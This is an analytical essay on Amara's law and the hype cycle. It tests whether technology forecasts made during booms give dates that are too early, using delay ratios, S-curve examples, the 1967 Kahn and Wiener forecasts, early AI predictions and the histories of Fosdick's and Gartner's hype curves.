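# Amara's law, hype cycles and technology forecasts made during booms

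## What the claim says and how to test it

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, an American researcher who headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. People quote it most often during a boom, when investment, press coverage and company formation around a technology rise much faster than its use. In 1995 the research firm Gartner put a similar idea into a model, the hype cycle, in which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and then recover as it matures.

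Amara's law matters in practice because firms, investors and governments commit money based on forecasts that give dates, and many of those forecasts are made during booms. If boom-time forecasts usually give dates that are too early, readers can correct them by pushing the dates back. This correction would matter a good deal for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating most work. To find out whether the correction is right, and how large it should be, we first have to restate the law as a claim that evidence could contradict.

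### Two claims in one sentence

The saying combines two claims. The first is that short-run forecasts are too early, so the predicted date arrives before the event has happened. The second is that long-run forecasts are too modest, so by some later date the technology has changed more than the forecaster expected. Either claim can be false when the other is true. A technology may disappoint at first and keep disappointing, or it may exceed expectations from the day it goes on sale. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, likes the saying but concedes that the second claim can fail. The former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes him as writing that "Not all technologies get underestimated in the long term", though Brooks thinks AI most likely does.

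In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, the economist Shane Greenstein traces both the short-run overestimate and the long-run underestimate to technologists' habit of looking at the technology and neglecting the economic system it enters. In the short run, they overlook what slows adoption. A product that is plainly better in the laboratory still has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and the routines of people who were content with the old way. They also overlook how much improvements accumulate over the long run, as thousands of firms and users experiment in parallel and build on each other's results. He argues that nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025.

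The friction half of this argument fits almost any technology. The accumulation half works only if the frictions eventually ease, and Greenstein assumes they do. His main long-run examples are the internet and digital music, where they did. For a technology that users never adopted, the same reasoning would correctly explain the early disappointment but lead us to expect a recovery that never came.

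The bigger obstacle to a test is that Amara's law gives no length for the short run or the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) pairs it with a more exact maxim that the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider passed on in 1965: people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. An observer can judge Licklider's version after ten years, but a defender of Amara's can always say that the long run has not arrived.

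The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, reckons that people expect too much of an innovation over the first ten years and too little over the first 20, and get it about right at 15. His own examples do not fit this timing. Richard Trevithick developed the first steam locomotive in 1802, and by 1814 the general view was that it would never be practical. Engineers had perfected light bulbs, dynamos and motors by 1885, but electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the next century. The networked world of William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer* still looked overrated 15 years after publication, when by Ridley's estimate expectations should have been about right.

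Because Amara's law doesn't specify when the short run ends, the turning point can be placed afterwards to fit the history. Brooks tells the story of satellite navigation in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme repeatedly in the 1980s, and first used the system in war in 1991. An observer in 1988 had seen ten years of disappointment and could not have used Amara's law to tell whether the long run was three years away, thirty years away or not coming. Brooks remarks that an optimist and a pessimist can read the saying differently, and he asks how long the long term is.

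Amara may not have minded that his saying doesn't specify how long the short run and the long run are. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under him, told Ridley that Amara regarded it as an observation and a heuristic more than a law. A heuristic doesn't need numbers, but anyone testing the claim has to set those lengths before looking at the outcomes.

### Capability, adoption and impact

"Effect" is also a vague word, which causes much of the disagreement over old forecasts. It can mean capability (what a technology can do), adoption (how widely people use it) or impact (what that use changes in output, jobs or daily life). These tend to arrive in that order, often years apart, so a forecast can be right about capability and badly wrong about adoption or impact.

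Greenstein's example is the MP3 file, which succeeded technically because it made music files small enough to send over networks and kept the sound acceptable. The file-sharing service Napster then showed that people wanted music in that form. But there were no licences, payment system or settled law, and the record companies had strong reasons to resist. A forecast that music would travel over networks would have come true quickly, but a forecast that the music business would depend on networked music for its income would have taken about two decades to come true, until streaming services had combined licensing, payment and distribution.

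Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, describes this as a general pattern in which people underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept. One reason is that factory equipment changes slowly. In his earlier essay he points out that factories still run on programmable logic controllers, a type of control computer that dates from 1968, and that one large manufacturer of them aims for three software upgrades every 20 years. Another reason is that buyers may want something other than what the engineers built. Greenstein describes VideaHealth, a company whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists were glad of the help, but they were won over by coloured overlays that they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling.

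A forecast may be impossible to score if it does not make clear which of the three it concerns. Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) gives a prediction from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in a different decade depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

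Researchers who score forecasts therefore have to choose a measure, and the choice affects the result. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored 81 predictions about 2020 from books and reports of the 1990s. They measured capability, counting whether a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use, and the forecasts did well. They rejected impact and adoption, which other studies had used, because armies often field new weapons only when a war makes them necessary, and technology forecasters are not trying to predict wars.

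The test is lopsided for checking Amara's law, though, because Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if the system existed "in 2020 or earlier". A technology that arrived 15 years ahead of the forecast scored the same as one that arrived on time. The rule can therefore catch forecasts that expected a technology too soon, but not those that expected it too late, which are the subject of the second half of the law.

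### The delay ratio

The delay ratio measures both errors. It is the time an event actually took, counted from the day of the forecast, divided by the time the forecast allowed. Suppose someone forecasts in 2000 that something will happen in 2004, and it happens in 2010. The forecast allowed four years and the event took ten, so the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5. If the event had happened in 2002, the ratio would have been 2/4 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, a ratio above 1 means the predicted date was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late.

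The delay ratio makes forecasts of different lengths comparable, and some studies already use something similar. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as a success if the event fell within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year, which is a delay ratio of 0.7 to 1.3. About 38% of their forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, as did 14% of those that looked eleven years or more ahead. These rates don't show whether the failed forecasts were too early or too late, so they cannot by themselves support or refute Amara's law.

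The ratio exaggerates small errors when the forecast horizon is short. An event that comes two years late gives a ratio of 3 if the forecast allowed one year, and 1.1 if it allowed twenty. A collection with many one-year forecasts will therefore show high ratios even where the errors, in years, are small.

Forecasts that have not come true are harder to score. If the event forecast for 2004 had still not happened in 2010, the ratio would have no final value. We would know only that it was more than 2.5, and that minimum would rise with every year of waiting. Leaving such cases out for lack of a final ratio would exclude the worst forecasts in the set.

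Suppose five forecasts each allowed five years. Three of the events happened after five, six and eight years, giving ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. The other two have not happened after fifteen years, so their ratios are above 3. The three that came true average 1.27, which looks respectable. With the other two included, the average is at least 1.96, and it will keep rising until both events happen. The median, or middle value, will stay at 1.6 whether or not the last two events happen, so it is the safer figure to report when fewer than half of the forecasts remain open.

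Interpreting the ratio as a measure of bias also assumes that the forecast date was the forecaster's best guess, which it may not have been. If a forecaster thought an event equally likely to come before or after 2004, it should come late half the time, so a late arrival is no sign of bias. If 2004 was the earliest date they thought possible, they expected a ratio above 1. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters often give no degree of confidence, and otherwise use words like "possibly" and "likely". Many of Kott and Perconti's sources had hedged, for example by saying that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, and Kott and Perconti rewrote these forecasts as plain assertions in order to score them.

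### One forecast, three outcomes

The usual explanation of why the law should hold, given in Saffo's *Embracing Uncertainty* (2008), is that people expect progress to follow a straight line, while new technologies follow S-curves, which start slowly, speed up and level off near a ceiling. A worked example shows how much of the law this explains.

Let a forecaster expect adoption to rise from zero by 4 percentage points a year. Let actual adoption follow the logistic curve, the standard S-curve:

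adoption in year t = C / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (t − m)))

Here C is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling), 0.5 is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The table compares the forecast with three versions of the curve. All figures are percentages of possible users.

| Year | Forecast | Ceiling 100%, midpoint year 12 | Ceiling 10%, midpoint year 12 | Ceiling 100%, midpoint year 3 |
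|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 27 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 0.3 | 73 |
| 10 | 40 | 27 | 2.7 | 97 |
| 12 | 48 | 50 | 5 | 99 |
| 15 | 60 | 82 | 8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 80 | 98 | 9.8 | 100 |

With a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at year 12, the result matches Amara's law. At year 5 the forecast is 20%, but actual adoption is about 3%. The two lines cross shortly before year 12, and by year 15 the forecast is 60%, well short of the actual 82%. The delay ratio shows the same pattern in time. The forecaster expected adoption to reach 20% in year 5, but it took 9.2 years, a ratio of 1.8. The forecast for 60% was year 15, but adoption got there in 12.8 years, a ratio of 0.85. Both errors come from assuming that adoption would follow a straight line when it followed a curve.

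The crossing point depends as much on the forecast as on the technology. Someone who expected adoption to grow by 2 points a year would have seen the lines cross at about year 9. Someone who expected 8 points a year would have forecast universal adoption by the middle of year 12, when actual adoption was 56%, and would have been too high throughout the technology's rise. This matters for booms because boom forecasts are bold, and a bold enough forecast is too high throughout the rise even if the technology ends up in every home.

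If the ceiling is lowered to 10% and nothing else changes, the forecast is too high in year 1 and still too high in year 20. Adoption never reaches the forecast 20%, so the delay ratio for that forecast keeps growing. Brooks gives a real example from his own extrapolations. To impress sponsors, he used to show how much music an iPod costing $400 or less could store, which was 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. Continuing that trend for another ten years gives 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone when he wrote had 256. Storage had stopped growing at that pace once the device could hold all the music and pictures that a reasonable person owned.

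In the last case, the ceiling is back at 100% and the midpoint moves to year 3. The forecast is now too low from the start, so there is no short-run overestimate to explain. A careful forecaster would have noticed that adoption is already 18% on the day of the forecast, but even a straight line starting at 18% reaches only 38% at year 5, when actual adoption is 73%.

Amara's law describes only the first of the three curves. We can't tell from Saffo's geometry which curve a new technology is on, and the first two look alike in the early years. At year 5, one technology has reached 3% of its possible users and the other 0.3%, and both fall short of a 20% forecast.

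### Why the second half looks truer than it may be

People looking for examples of the law think of electricity, the internet and GPS, which all succeeded. Technologies on the low-ceiling curve do not come to mind because nobody uses them. This survivorship bias barely affects the evidence for the first half of the law, since successes and failures alike tend to have disappointed someone early on. But it makes the second half look better supported than it is, because a technology has to have had a large effect before anyone can say that people underestimated it.

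The remedy is to start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) used the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, ten a year. The editors had promised a profound effect on the economy, so Funk looked up the size of each market in about 2015, a rough measure of impact. Fourteen of the forty had sales below $100 million, including T-rays, glycomics and airborne networks, which few people would now mention when arguing about Amara's law. Even with this list, Funk dropped seven entries because they were too vague to match with any market data.

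Such a list captures overestimates better than underestimates, because technologies that everyone underestimated may never have been included. Funk also names eight large markets that the magazine missed, the biggest being smartphones. But he found them by searching the business press for successes, so the selection again relies on hindsight. The evidence for the second half of the law is weaker because long-run underestimation is hard to sample fairly.

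### What a test of boom forecasts needs

The claim that matters most for decisions is that forecasts made during booms predict events too early, which is a narrower claim than Amara's. Testing it requires dated forecasts of events that a stranger could check. Muehlhauser quotes some that meet this standard, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Requiring dates can exclude good forecasts. Kott and Perconti had to leave out a 1992 study that they thought prescient because its author had not specified a time horizon. The remaining forecasts come from people willing to commit to specific predictions, who may be bolder or more careful than other forecasters.

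The test also needs a way to identify booms that does not depend on how they ended. If a period is called a boom because a crash followed it, nearly all the forecasts made in it will have predicted events too early, and the finding is circular. Eugene Fama, a financial economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance, had asked for a systematic way to do so. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) responded in *Bubbles for Fama* with a rule based only on past prices. According to CXO Advisory's *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns* (2024), an industry qualifies if its shares have risen by more than 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, and by at least 50% over five years.

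The rule picked out 40 American episodes since 1928. According to the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor, 21 crashed and 19 did not. Health care shares, one of the 19, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. Someone who searched for past bubbles by looking for crashes would have missed all 19 and concluded that steep rises always end in a crash. Greenwood and his co-authors found that a steep rise makes a crash much more likely but does not, on average, predict unusually low returns.

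Share prices are an imperfect marker of technology booms. They exist only for listed companies, which rules out most of the early history of AI, and they do not measure use, which is half of what defines a boom. But the same method works with investment, press coverage or company formation. Researchers can choose a threshold, apply it to every technology, and only then look at what happened.

Finally, boom forecasts have to be compared with forecasts made outside booms, because people who plan projects run late in quiet years too. Suppose that boom forecasts had a median delay ratio of 2.0 and calm-period forecasts had one of 1.6. The boom would then account for a factor of 1.25, and the remaining factor of 1.6 would be ordinary optimism, which a reader should correct for in any year. The two groups of forecasts must also look about equally far ahead. Of the nine forecast attributes that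 Fye and colleagues examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. If forecasters tend to name nearer dates during booms, some of the difference between the groups will be due to the horizon, and researchers who ignore this will wrongly attribute that part to the boom.

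## The saying and the forecasts of the 1960s to 1980s

### Licklider, Amara and Gates

None of the people who put Amara's law into circulation tested it against a set of forecasts. Licklider's version, which contrasts one year with five or ten, comes from his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*. Futility Closet quotes him calling it "a modern maxim", so he was presumably repeating an existing saying.

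Part of the idea had already appeared in print in 1963, when Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, wrote that people extrapolate along a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, which makes most prophecies "far too conservative". Muehlhauser (2016) reprints the passage in a study of past AI forecasts. Saffo gave the same straight-line explanation in 2008, but Shannon used it only to explain why people expect too little. Shannon's other reason was that forecasters work from past trends and can't foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes.

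Amara's sentence is hard to date, and Ridley thinks its context is unclear as well. Amara ran the Institute for the Future from 1971 to 1990. Futility Closet dates the sentence to 1978 but names no book, report or speech. According to Farnam Street's *Gates' Law*, he was telling colleagues this in the 1960s. Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, told Ridley that the original was probably buried in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. The earliest copies Saffo could vouch for were notes in his own journals from the mid-1980s. No printed text of the sentence from 1978 has come to light, but one may exist, since Amara wrote several reports that year, including one on the social impact of computers.

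The wording is uncertain too. In 2001 Richard Dalton of the Institute for the Future wrote to a newsletter that had credited the remark to Saffo. He said it was Amara's, but that his colleagues disagreed about the exact words. Brian Atkins preserved the message in a mailing-list post that year. Saffo traced vaguer forms of the idea to the early 1900s and credited Amara with stating it crisply and applying it to business forecasting.

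Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a version of the saying in the afterword to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, writing that people often expect too much of the next two years and too little of the next ten. The quotation site WIST (2023) treats this as the first use of his wording.

The three versions make different claims, so the same evidence could confirm one and refute another. Licklider's is about what people can do, which is roughly capability. Amara's is about a technology's effect, which is closer to impact, and Gates's covers anything that might happen.

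### Predictions made between 1890 and 1940

Evidence on the accuracy of old forecasts already existed by the time Amara supposedly made his remark. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true.

Wise also compared how often predictions of change and predictions of no change failed. If people habitually expected too much change, their predictions of change should have failed more often, and the reverse if they habitually expected too little. He found no significant difference. This result doesn't support the idea that forecasters lean in one direction overall. It doesn't refute Amara's law either, because short-run overestimates and long-run underestimates could cancel out in a sample that mixes near and distant dates.

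Wise's clearest result was that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. General technical expertise had at best a weak relation to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field had none.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

The best-known long-range forecast of the 1960s is a list of one hundred technical innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They considered these innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Kahn had become known for his work on nuclear strategy at RAND and then co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that turned to long-range forecasting in the mid-1960s.

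After the century ended, Richard Albright had the list scored, and reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) that the judges considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. They gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good prediction that had come true, a 3 to something that might still happen, a 4 to a forecast that was simply wrong, and a 5 to one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

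Averaging these ratings can give odd results. A forecast rated 1 by four judges and 3 by the other four would average 2 and pass, although half the panel thought it had not happened. A forecast rated 2 by five judges and 3 by the other three would average about 2.4 and fail, although most of the panel thought it had happened. Muehlhauser notes that averages are technically inappropriate for a scale like this, but guesses that they made little difference to the overall result.

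The judges gave their best ratings to these four forecasts:

- cheap, high-capacity communication over local, regional and worldwide networks
- pervasive business use of computers
- direct satellite broadcasts to homes
- many uses for lasers and masers (a maser is the microwave counterpart of a laser)

The four worst forecasts were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining and power generation. The judges agreed most on plainly worded forecasts and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

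A score of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they expected 90 of the hundred to happen and only 45 did, they were much more overconfident than untrained people, who are right 70 to 80% of the time when they claim 90% confidence on medium or hard general-knowledge questions.

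Muehlhauser considers a more generous reading, in which "great likelihood" meant something like 65 to 90%. Even at 65%, at least 58 of the 90 forecasts that Kahn and Wiener agreed with should have come true. He rejects this reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range goes up to odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so each of the hundred innovations on the main list should have been more likely than that.

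Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks hundreds of its statements still read most naturally as predictions, and this seems right for a list headed "very likely". His stronger reservation is that nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same hundred items, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did worse than their contemporaries would have, or whether 45% was a respectable score on a hard list.

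### Computing and everything else

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, according to the abstract that Bell Labs published, and no other group scored above 50%. The other eight were infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle. If all nine groups had been the same size, these eight would have averaged about 41%, or half the rate for computing.

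Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing easier to predict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Such a steady trend would help a forecaster because it gives a rough date by which a computation will be cheap enough to be useful. Kahn and Wiener had no similar trend to help them forecast when people would be able to hibernate.

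Four years earlier, the economist John Kay had reached a similar conclusion about the Hudson Institute's forecasts. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) writes that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

Kay's claim that forecasters underestimated computing is compatible with Albright's finding that they got it right. Kay was writing about the pace of change, while Albright's judges scored whether an innovation had arrived. A forecaster can be right that something will exist and still badly underestimate how far it will go. For example, the forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" came true, and would have done so even if computers in 2000 had been a hundred times slower.

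### Long runs that disappointed

The Kahn and Wiener list is relevant to Amara's law because its forecasts looked 33 years ahead, longer than the ten years in Licklider's and Gates's versions and the 20 years over which Ridley says people expect too little. According to the law, forecasts this long should have been too modest, but most were too bold, since more than half of the innovations had not arrived by the end of the period.

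Some of the missing innovations may only have been late. An item that had still not arrived by 2026, such as human hibernation for months, has a delay ratio of at least 1.8, since 59 years have passed and the forecast allowed up to 33. Others may never arrive, because people don't want them. Kay points out that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible in 1998, but shoppers didn't want them. Easing the frictions that Greenstein describes would not help a product that people don't want.

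A long-run forecast can be too high even after a technology works, as examples from transport show. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976, stopped flying in 2003, and has had no successor in airline service. Astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969 and have not done so since 1972. Someone who extrapolated from either achievement would have been right about what the technology could do but would have overestimated its adoption over the next half-century. Both technologies followed the low-ceiling curve described in the last section.

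This evidence is also biased, because the list leaves out whatever Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee. But it does show that the underestimates that make the law seem obvious come largely from computing. Licklider and Gates both worked in that field, which may be why the saying seemed true to them.

The list is also weak evidence about booms, because nobody has shown that investment or press coverage was unusually high in 1967 across all nine of Albright's groups. AI is a better source of forecasts that clearly came from a boom.

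### AI forecasts from 1956 to 1973

AI became a field of research at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between that year and 1973. From the histories he read, he concluded that some, but not all, of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades of work.

Two beliefs encouraged them. The first was that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so a program that mastered it would reveal principles that applied everywhere else. The second was that scientists would soon find out how the human mind worked. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, most researchers at first thought their ignorance of the mind was a minor problem that would be solved in a few years.

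Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the most testable forecasts. In a 1957 talk he said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess forecast came true after 40 years, a delay ratio of 4, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. The music forecast has no definite ratio, because Simon didn't say how many critics had to accept the music or how much value was considerable. A reader who thinks it still hasn't come true would put the ratio at 6.9 or more.

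Even the chess result is less favourable to Simon than a ratio of 4 suggests. He and his colleagues cared about chess because they thought it would lead to general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

The table lists Simon's chess forecast and four others from the period that had an exact or approximate date. I.J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker, and Marvin Minsky was a founder of AI research at MIT. If the event has not happened, the ratio is the minimum as of 2026.

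| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Date given | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is the world's chess champion | 1967 | 4.0 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | at least 3.3 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | at least 4.0 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation (taken as 30 years) | at least 1.9 |
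| Good, 1970 | A machine far surpasses any human intellect | 1994, give or take ten years | at least 2.3 |

Minsky's forecast is loose enough that some people would say today's systems fulfil it. If so, his ratio stops at about 2.

Good's forecast date for machine intelligence moved later between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 for the explosive growth in science that would follow. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, 16 years after the date he had given in 1962.

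### How widely researchers shared this optimism

These five forecasts are famous because they were bold, so they are a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss how soon human-level AI would arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about dates. Only five of the 65 individual AI forecasts in a collection he examined were made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists.

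Some of the famous forecasts are also weaker evidence than they appear. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky immediately denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article contains errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later claimed to have agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing that range before 1981, by which time the field's early forecasts had failed, so Minsky may have misremembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

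Muehlhauser also doubts the usual reading of Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that needed flexible movement in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. But the passage could also mean that machines would be able to do these jobs and people would still be employed in them, because Simon wrote that machines would be capable of the work "technologically" and then discussed which jobs it would pay to give them. A firm may keep employing people for work that a machine could do if the machine is more valuable elsewhere. On this reading, Simon's bold forecast about capability has not held up, but his more modest forecast about adoption has.

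The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 (percentages are rounded). The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. Its delay ratio so far is at least 1.1 if the median was close to 50 years, and at least 2.7 if it was close to 20. Simon's 1957 and 1960 forecasts have ratios of 4 and at least 3.3.

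The largest group of respondents said more than 50 years, and they may yet turn out to be right. The survey came late in the boom, after the field had had some disappointments, so opinion in 1960 may have been more optimistic. No earlier survey exists to check this against, and Muehlhauser knew of no other until 2005.

Some forecasts of the period were more cautious. In 1960 Licklider reported that a study group for the US Air Force expected machines to do little independent thinking of military significance before 1980. He proposed that people and computers work closely together in the meantime, and said the 15 years he allowed for this might be "10 or 500". Shannon expected remarkable advances from rule-of-thumb programs over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated neural networks unless scientists learned much more about the brain. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert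 Dreyfus criticised the field's methods in a report for RAND. Most AI researchers ignored him or misdescribed his argument, but Muehlhauser judged his criticisms largely correct.

A careful reader in the 1960s could therefore have found reasons for doubt, but would have had to look beyond the field's most prominent people. Muehlhauser admits he can't be sure he would have done so.

### From general intelligence to expert systems

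Historians disagree about when the first AI boom ended. Some date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding, to about 1973. In that year the British government received a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, which led it to stop funding AI research in all but two universities, and the American defence research agency was also cutting back. Others point to 1966, when a committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and the US government cancelled its funding for the work. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". These differences affect tests of boom forecasts, because a forecast from 1975 was made during a slump on one account and during a boom on another.

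The histories agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be. They turned to expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists to one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, which saved it about $10 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

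This boom made different promises from the earlier one. Muehlhauser concludes, though he calls the evidence mixed, that investors and journalists were excited about useful narrow programs, not human-level AI. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but went on to describe how hard even simple programs were to build. The same writer said in 1984 that expert systems would outperform human experts only in a few very specialised uses. He thought it unrealistic to hope for, among other things, a medical system better than any doctor or software that would gather information from many sources and draw conclusions from it.

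Researchers who remembered the 1960s gave warnings during the boom. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel discussion at which the AI scientist Drew McDermott said that expectations might be too high and could "eventually result in disaster". He was right about the danger but gave no date. The industry kept growing for about four more years, so a company that followed his warning in 1984 would have missed much of the growth. The industry collapsed at the end of the decade, and many of the AI companies failed.

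The warnings also show that researchers had changed their behaviour after the first boom. The collection that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were made by estimating the computing power of the human brain and extending the trend in computers until it reached that level, and they had little to do with expert systems. The 1980s therefore had a clear boom and crash, but almost no forecasts that could show whether the boom made people expect human-level AI sooner.

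## The hype cycle model, 1992 to 2003

### Fosdick's two curves

Expert systems were one of the examples behind the hype cycle. In *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (1992), the consultant Howard Fosdick drew two curves on one graph for managers of corporate computing departments, who had to choose technologies before anyone knew which would last. The usability curve showed how useful a technology was to these departments as it matured. The publicity curve showed how much attention it received, and he listed ways to measure this, such as counting trade-press articles, conferences and the industry analysts discussing it. On his graph, publicity peaked well before usefulness did, and had faded by the time large numbers of companies relied on the technology every day.

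Fosdick's neatest example was the database DB2. IBM announced it in 1983 and released it in 1985, but he thought it became usable only in 1987. By 1990 it dominated its market. The press had paid it most attention between 1983 and 1985, and by 1992, when 6,000 sites ran it, conferences had moved on to newer databases. The operating system Unix was adopted more slowly. Several publications announced a "Year of UNIX" in the early 1980s, one of them twice, but Fosdick thought it wasn't ready for business until late in the decade. In 1992 it still didn't have the market share its promoters had predicted.

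Expert systems became one more tool, though analysts had said they would make traditional programmers obsolete within a decade. Companies adopted them on a large scale only after versions appeared that ran on existing computers and worked with programs in COBOL, a standard language for business software. Fosdick remembered predictions in mid-1980s *Fortune* articles that expert systems would transform commercial computing by 1990, which are bolder than those in the two *Fortune* articles that Muehlhauser read.

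All three technologies found users, so the examples can't show what happens to one that fails. Fosdick drew the usability curve for a technology "that succeeds" and admitted that he could not verify the graph with numbers. To check whether a technology had got past the hype, he told managers to ask the seller for companies that had made it work and to find out whether a non-profit users' group existed. A buyer whose supplier could name no such company might be testing the product for everyone else.

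### Gartner's single line

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, published the better-known version in 1995. According to the biographical note in Fenn and Raskino's *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, she had previously worked at the IT company Logica on speech recognition, interactive television and knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems. Gartner later cited technologies from all three fields as examples of slow or disappointing ones.

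People disagree about how much Fenn took from Fosdick. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrencies, writes that she adapted Fosdick's graph and his phrase "hype phase" for her report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. Fosdick says that Gartner often failed to credit him. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, which draws on an interview with her co-author Mark Raskino, begins the story with Fenn noticing the pattern herself. Gartner's own explanation of the model, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), credits "Howard Fosdick and others" with observing that hype comes before maturity.

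The 1995 chart plotted each technology as a point on one line. According to Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), the "information superhighway" and wireless communications were near the peak, while virtual reality and video conferencing were on their way down.

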